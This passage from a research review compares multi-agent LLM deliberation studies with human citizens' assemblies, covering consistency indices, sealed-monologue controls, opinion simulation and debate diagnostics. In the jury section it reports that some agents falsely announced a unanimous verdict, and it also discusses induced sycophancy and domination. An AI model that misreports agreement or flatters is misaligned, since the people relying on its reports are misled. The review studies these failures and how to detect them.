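Niemeyer and colleagues' original definition is slightly different. They plot each pair as a point, with c on one axis and p on the other, and measure its perpendicular distance from the line c = p. That distance is the gap divided by √2, so a gap of 0.2 becomes about 0.14. They report that random answers give a score close to 0, that strongly negative scores are a hypothetical extreme, and that most cases fall between 0 and 1. The software package *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026) offers both an "original" and an "adjusted" formula for calculating the index. Scores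 from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same version of the index.

The index has usually risen when people deliberate. It rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied, and the average increase in their statistical model was 0.113. In the Daintree case, it rose from −0.07 to 0.49. In a Swedish study, it rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only took the survey twice.

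Artificial consensus among language models looks like excellent reasoning on this index, because five agents that give identical answers have no gaps and score a perfect 1 without any discussion. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that conformity on both reasons and preferences would raise the score. They argue that it doesn't explain their results, because people answered in private and even pairs who still disagreed became more consistent. Copies of one model can agree without any pressure to conform, so the index needs to be paired with a measure of diversity.

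### What could serve as a single-model control

The index compares participants with one another, so it can't score single-model generation directly. One possible control is a survey-only arm, where several agents take the survey twice. This measures how much their answers change without discussion in between, but it still uses several agents.

A closer control would be to give one model all the value profiles in a single prompt and have it fill in the survey for each profile, before and after writing out the arguments. If its answers became as consistent as the group's, the exchange between agents would have added nothing measurable by the index.

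Another control would have residents take the survey, read a draft written by either a single model or a group of agents, and take the survey again. This would test whether the draft helped residents understand their disagreement, which probably matters more to a city than how well the agents understood their own.

Researchers can also score one model as if it were a member of a human group. In a 2025 study that Flechtner describes, the developers of the DRI software compared 54 models with 526 people who had deliberated in 24 cases. The people averaged 0.34 and the models 0.18, and people did better in 19 of the 24 cases. The models answered without reading any deliberation, so the study compares models working alone with people who had already deliberated. Scoring agents against the same people after the agents had held a group discussion would show whether the discussion had brought the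 agents closer to the people's scores.

### DelibSim: five agents on an assembly's topic

*Can LLMs deliberate?* introduced DelibSim, the simulation that supplies most of the data for Flechtner's critique. Five agents discuss a topic from a real citizens' assembly over two rounds and take the assembly's survey before and after. The study tested 11 model configurations, with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 12 topics under three conditions. Five repeats of each combination gave 1,980 runs. One condition used only the survey, and the other two, with 1,320 runs between them, included a discussion. Of these two, one used a basic prompt to deliberate, and the other used a "normative" prompt that also told agents to engage with others' arguments and avoid premature consensus.

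| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality (0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in the index | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Diversity before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 | −1.21 |

The agents' figures are for the normative prompt, except for discourse quality, which covers both prompts. The human discourse score comes from a European deliberative poll, and the other human figures from the 12 assemblies.

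The agents' discussions were about as good as people's, as measured by AQuA. Their gain of 0.029 on the index was tiny, equivalent to the average gap between a pair's reasons and preferences shrinking by about 0.015. One statistical test found this gain reliable, but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.004 to 0.076, includes zero. Flechtner puts the gain at roughly 30% of the human one. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, however, because the agents' figure is the difference from the survey-only arm, while the human figure is the change from before to after.

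The gain also depended on the topic. It was largest, at about 0.24, for a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and was negative for Swiss healthcare reform and a policy on begging in Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that deliberation between models works on practical questions and fails on contested ones. The pattern is plausible, but there were only 12 topics, and the results for individual topics were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. A night cap could count as either practical or contested, because it is a local matter that involves a conflict of values.

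The low diversity is partly a result of the design. Every agent in a group received the same instructions, and the researchers set the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. Under these conditions, copies of one model should give nearly the same answers. The groups that mixed model families provide better evidence, and their diversity started at only about 9.5, half the human level.

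Flechtner also emphasizes that people's views moved closer together during discussion, while the agents' views moved slightly apart. But agents that start almost in agreement have little room to converge, and a small amount of noise would push them apart. When Xu and colleagues gave agents different nationalities, exchanging answers reduced their diversity.

### Personas built from real survey answers

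Flechtner ran a pilot of 60 deliberations on three topics with two models to see whether more varied agents would behave more like people. For each topic, a program sorted the assembly members into five clusters by their answers to the statements. A model then wrote a value profile for each cluster from the five statements that most set it apart, and each agent in a group received one profile.

This raised starting diversity from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index didn't improve, and its change of −0.058 could easily be chance. Agents came to agree more on the reasons (+0.066) but not on the policies (−0.008). People on the same topics moved closer on both, and more on the policies (+0.104) than on the reasons (+0.077). Flechtner takes this to mean that models adjust their reasons to fit their preferences.

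The data don't really support that reading. If agents had brought their reasons into line with their preferences, the gaps should have shrunk and the index should have risen. The agents' policy preferences may have stayed the same simply because the prompts had fixed them. Agents had instructions to hold their viewpoint consistently in the discussion and in both surveys. The profiles also had to describe which policies the viewpoint would support or oppose, although Flechtner had left preferences out of the clustering so that agents would work them out for themselves.

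The profiles probably exaggerated the disagreement too, since they stressed whatever made each cluster unusual. On energy policy, the five clusters had 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 members, yet each had one agent. A city that builds its agents this way would give a single resident with unusual views as much weight as the largest group.

### Changing sides without hearing anyone

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested whether agents that change their minds during a discussion are actually responding to one another. They used six models and policy questions from South Korean surveys, including whether to tackle environmental problems mainly through penalties or through voluntary efforts.

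In each debate, six agents with Korean personas, three on each side, spoke once per round for three rounds. They privately chose a side before the debate and after every round. In a control called a "sealed monologue", the same agents took the same number of turns, but each saw only its own previous statements. In a second control, agents answered the question again without speaking.

Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides during the debates, but the monologues ended with nearly the same splits. In five of the six models, the average final split differed between the two by less than half an agent out of six. A room-by-room comparison found some influence from peers, about a third of an agent per room beyond the normal variation between repeated runs. Most of it came from the question about penalties, the only one on which the personas' survey answers were fairly evenly split. Asking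 again changed 16% of answers but left the rooms close to an even split, so the agents' own speaking, rather than persuasion by peers, seems to account for much of the movement.

This arm is the closest any of these studies comes to a single-model control, because it gives each agent the same chance to think and removes only the exchange. Sela attributed the agreement that remained in the AI Council to debate capture, but that study had no such arm. Here, with different questions and newer models, most of the movement happened when agents had no debate to read.

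The monologues also matched or beat the debates on discourse quality. Two model judges gave them 2.15 out of 3 for justification, compared with 1.95 for the debates, and slightly higher scores for respect and concern for the common good. Debates in which no agent changed sides scored 1.95 out of 2 for respect, compared with 1.25 for debates in which one did. A high score is therefore a poor indicator of whether agents influenced one another. The scores are also not very reliable, because two of the researchers scored 105 turns themselves and agreed only weakly on justification, both with each other and with the judges.

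An agent's own earlier statements affected its position far more than its peers' statements did. Adding one line to the first-round prompt to restate the agent's starting side reduced movement in every model and almost eliminated it in GPT-6-sol, the study's main model. In another test, agents opened by arguing for an assigned side, and none switched. Hiding a same-side peer's turns when the agents chose a side made no difference, but hiding their own turns led 47% to switch. If the tenants' agent keeps demanding a 30-night cap, it may be because the agent can see its earlier demand, not because the hosts' critique was weak.

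### The Shin-Kori nuclear poll

Jang and colleagues then compared their agents with a panel of the South Korean public that considered in 2017 whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel at the start, after it had studied materials from both sides, and after a three-day session. For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party, and put them into 83 groups of six. The table shows what share of those who chose a side favoured resuming construction.

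| | Real panel | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |
| After sealed monologues | | 28% to 49% |

All six models finished with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel backed resuming it. Discussion also moved the agents' opinions by up to 18 percentage points, but barely changed the panel's overall share. Individual panel members may have changed their minds in opposite directions, but the organisers didn't release each person's later answers.

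Unlike the panel, the agents had no moderator and no experts to question, and they read only a summary of about 340 Korean characters for each side. These differences could explain some of the change after they read the material, but not the starting shares, which were already wrong in five of the six models. The same weakness appeared in the Korean surveys, where GPT-6-sol's personas were 31 points away from the public on average. When two demographic groups differed in the real survey, the personas matched the direction of the difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51.

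Knowing the real result doesn't seem to have affected the agents much. All the models could identify the winning side, but replacing the plant's name with an invented one brought none of them more than two points closer to the panel.

In a final test, each agent read one argument against its position, and the researchers varied only the label identifying who had made it. Agents switched sides less often when the argument was labeled as another participant's than when it had no label, and this held for all six models. When it was labeled as the agent's own last statement, 81% to 93% switched. This is another reason for the rental group to pass critiques on unsigned.

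### A jury that can't agree

By contrast, the agents in *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) usually failed to agree. They played the jurors of the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one man who doubts a murder charge gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. Ersoz ran the case 18 times with GPT-4o or Llama 4 Scout, and 17 runs ended without a unanimous verdict. GPT-4o jurors changed about one vote per run under every condition. Llama jurors changed two on average, and six when the prompt told them to keep an open mind. The only verdict, an acquittal, came from Llama jurors who had no assigned starting vote.

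Jang and colleagues' results suggest why these jurors were so stubborn. The jurors' prompts all listed arguments to raise, and in most runs they also stated a starting vote. Some prompts gave the juror a fixed temperament, such as absolute certainty that the defendant is guilty. Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier training from human feedback, but comparing two models that differ in many other ways can't establish that, as the paper largely concedes.

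The hung juries are also weaker evidence of failure than they appear. A run stopped after three votes in a row with no changes, so a jury could hang after 36 turns, or about three per juror. Each condition had only three runs, and there was no human jury for comparison. The dissenter's win in the film was scripted, so it doesn't show how a real jury would decide.

Transcripts of such groups can contain false claims of agreement. Some agents, mostly on Llama, announced that the jury was unanimous when it wasn't, and a few ended the scene with stage directions. A separate vote from each juror exposed the false claim. A rental group whose drafting agent reports that everyone now accepts the cap would need the same check.

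### Measuring domination, sycophancy and premature convergence

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, try to detect such failures from the debate itself. Their agents play stakeholders in city planning or political figures, and state in every round how far they agree with a proposal, on a five-point scale. A model judge also scores how well each agent justifies its position. From these the researchers calculate four measures:

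- Engagement is how much agents change their positions, with more weight for well-justified changes.
- Responsiveness is how often a justified change brings an agent closer to the rest of the group.
- Influence asymmetry is how unevenly agents draw others towards their own positions. It is 0 if all have equal influence, and about 0.42 if one agent in three has 80% of it.
- Balance falls if most of the convergence happens in a single round, or if the group swings back and forth. If three quarters of the convergence comes in one round, balance can't exceed 0.25.

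The researchers checked the measures by telling agents to misbehave. A dominating agent mainly worsened influence asymmetry, and settling early on one view mainly reduced balance. Sycophancy, meaning agreement without evidence, has no measure of its own, but it lowered engagement most.

Human annotators then compared 60 pairs of debates in each field and chose the debate in each pair with better deliberation. The average of the four measures matched their choice in 70% to 75% of cases, depending on the models and the field. A model judge matched it in 56% to 63%, and whether the group had reached consensus predicted it hardly better than chance. This is useful evidence against treating consensus as a sign of quality. However, the comparison favours the new measures because the annotators were instructed to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, the same qualities the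 measures were designed to capture.

A more basic problem with responsiveness is that a high score may only reflect the leanings of the model the agents share. Suppose six agents start three against three and one switches sides. The measure counts the switch as a response to the other five because the agent has moved closer to their average. But the agents in the sealed monologues switched just as readily without hearing anyone. Researchers can't rule out this explanation until they run the same agents in isolation and subtract that score.

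Pitre and colleagues compared groups of agents with each other but not with a single model working alone. On political questions, groups that mixed GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and Gemini 1.5 converged more gradually than same-model groups, with a balance of 0.20 against 0.12. The mixed groups were hardly more responsive (0.15 against 0.14), and influence within them was slightly less equal. Satisfaction with the outcome was also higher in the same-model groups, which fits the idea that copies of a model agree easily.

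### Tool or preview

Flechtner concludes that language models can support human deliberation but shouldn't take part in it as if their contributions were reasoned positions. They can summarise evidence, translate, help with moderation, or suggest considerations people have overlooked, as long as people decide what counts as a good reason. On this view, a city may ask a model what tenants might object to, but it can't treat an agent representing tenants as speaking for them.

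Flechtner applies the same standard to the Habermas Machine, whose statements participants preferred to those of human mediators. People may all accept a statement because they have reached a new understanding, or only because its wording is too vague to offend anyone. Flechtner doesn't call the result wrong, but suggests that a survey like the DRI's could help distinguish these explanations.

A real assembly takes months and a lot of money, so few policies ever get one. Jang and colleagues argue that a simulated assembly could give officials a preview of the arguments that will come up and of which groups might side with each other. Their results undermine the second use, because their agents got both the opening opinions and the changes in opinion wrong. They still consider the first use an open question. Their agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave over a debate,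 and most gave reasons for both sides.

A preview of arguments is also easier to use safely than a preview of opinions, because officials can check an objection on its merits. For instance, they can ask inspectors whether they can't count nights without the platforms' data. They have no similar way to check a forecast that 60% of residents will accept a 90-night cap. The greater risk is a missing argument, since nobody would notice if the agents never mentioned noise at night. Jang and colleagues couldn't measure this because they had data on people's opinions but not their reasons.

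It is also unclear whether a preview needs a group. Prakash's single model listed more risks and objections than his four agents did, and the sealed monologues were at least as well argued as the debates. A fair test would take the arguments members of a real assembly made and count how many appear in a single model's list, a set of monologues and a group's debate, with the same token budget for each.
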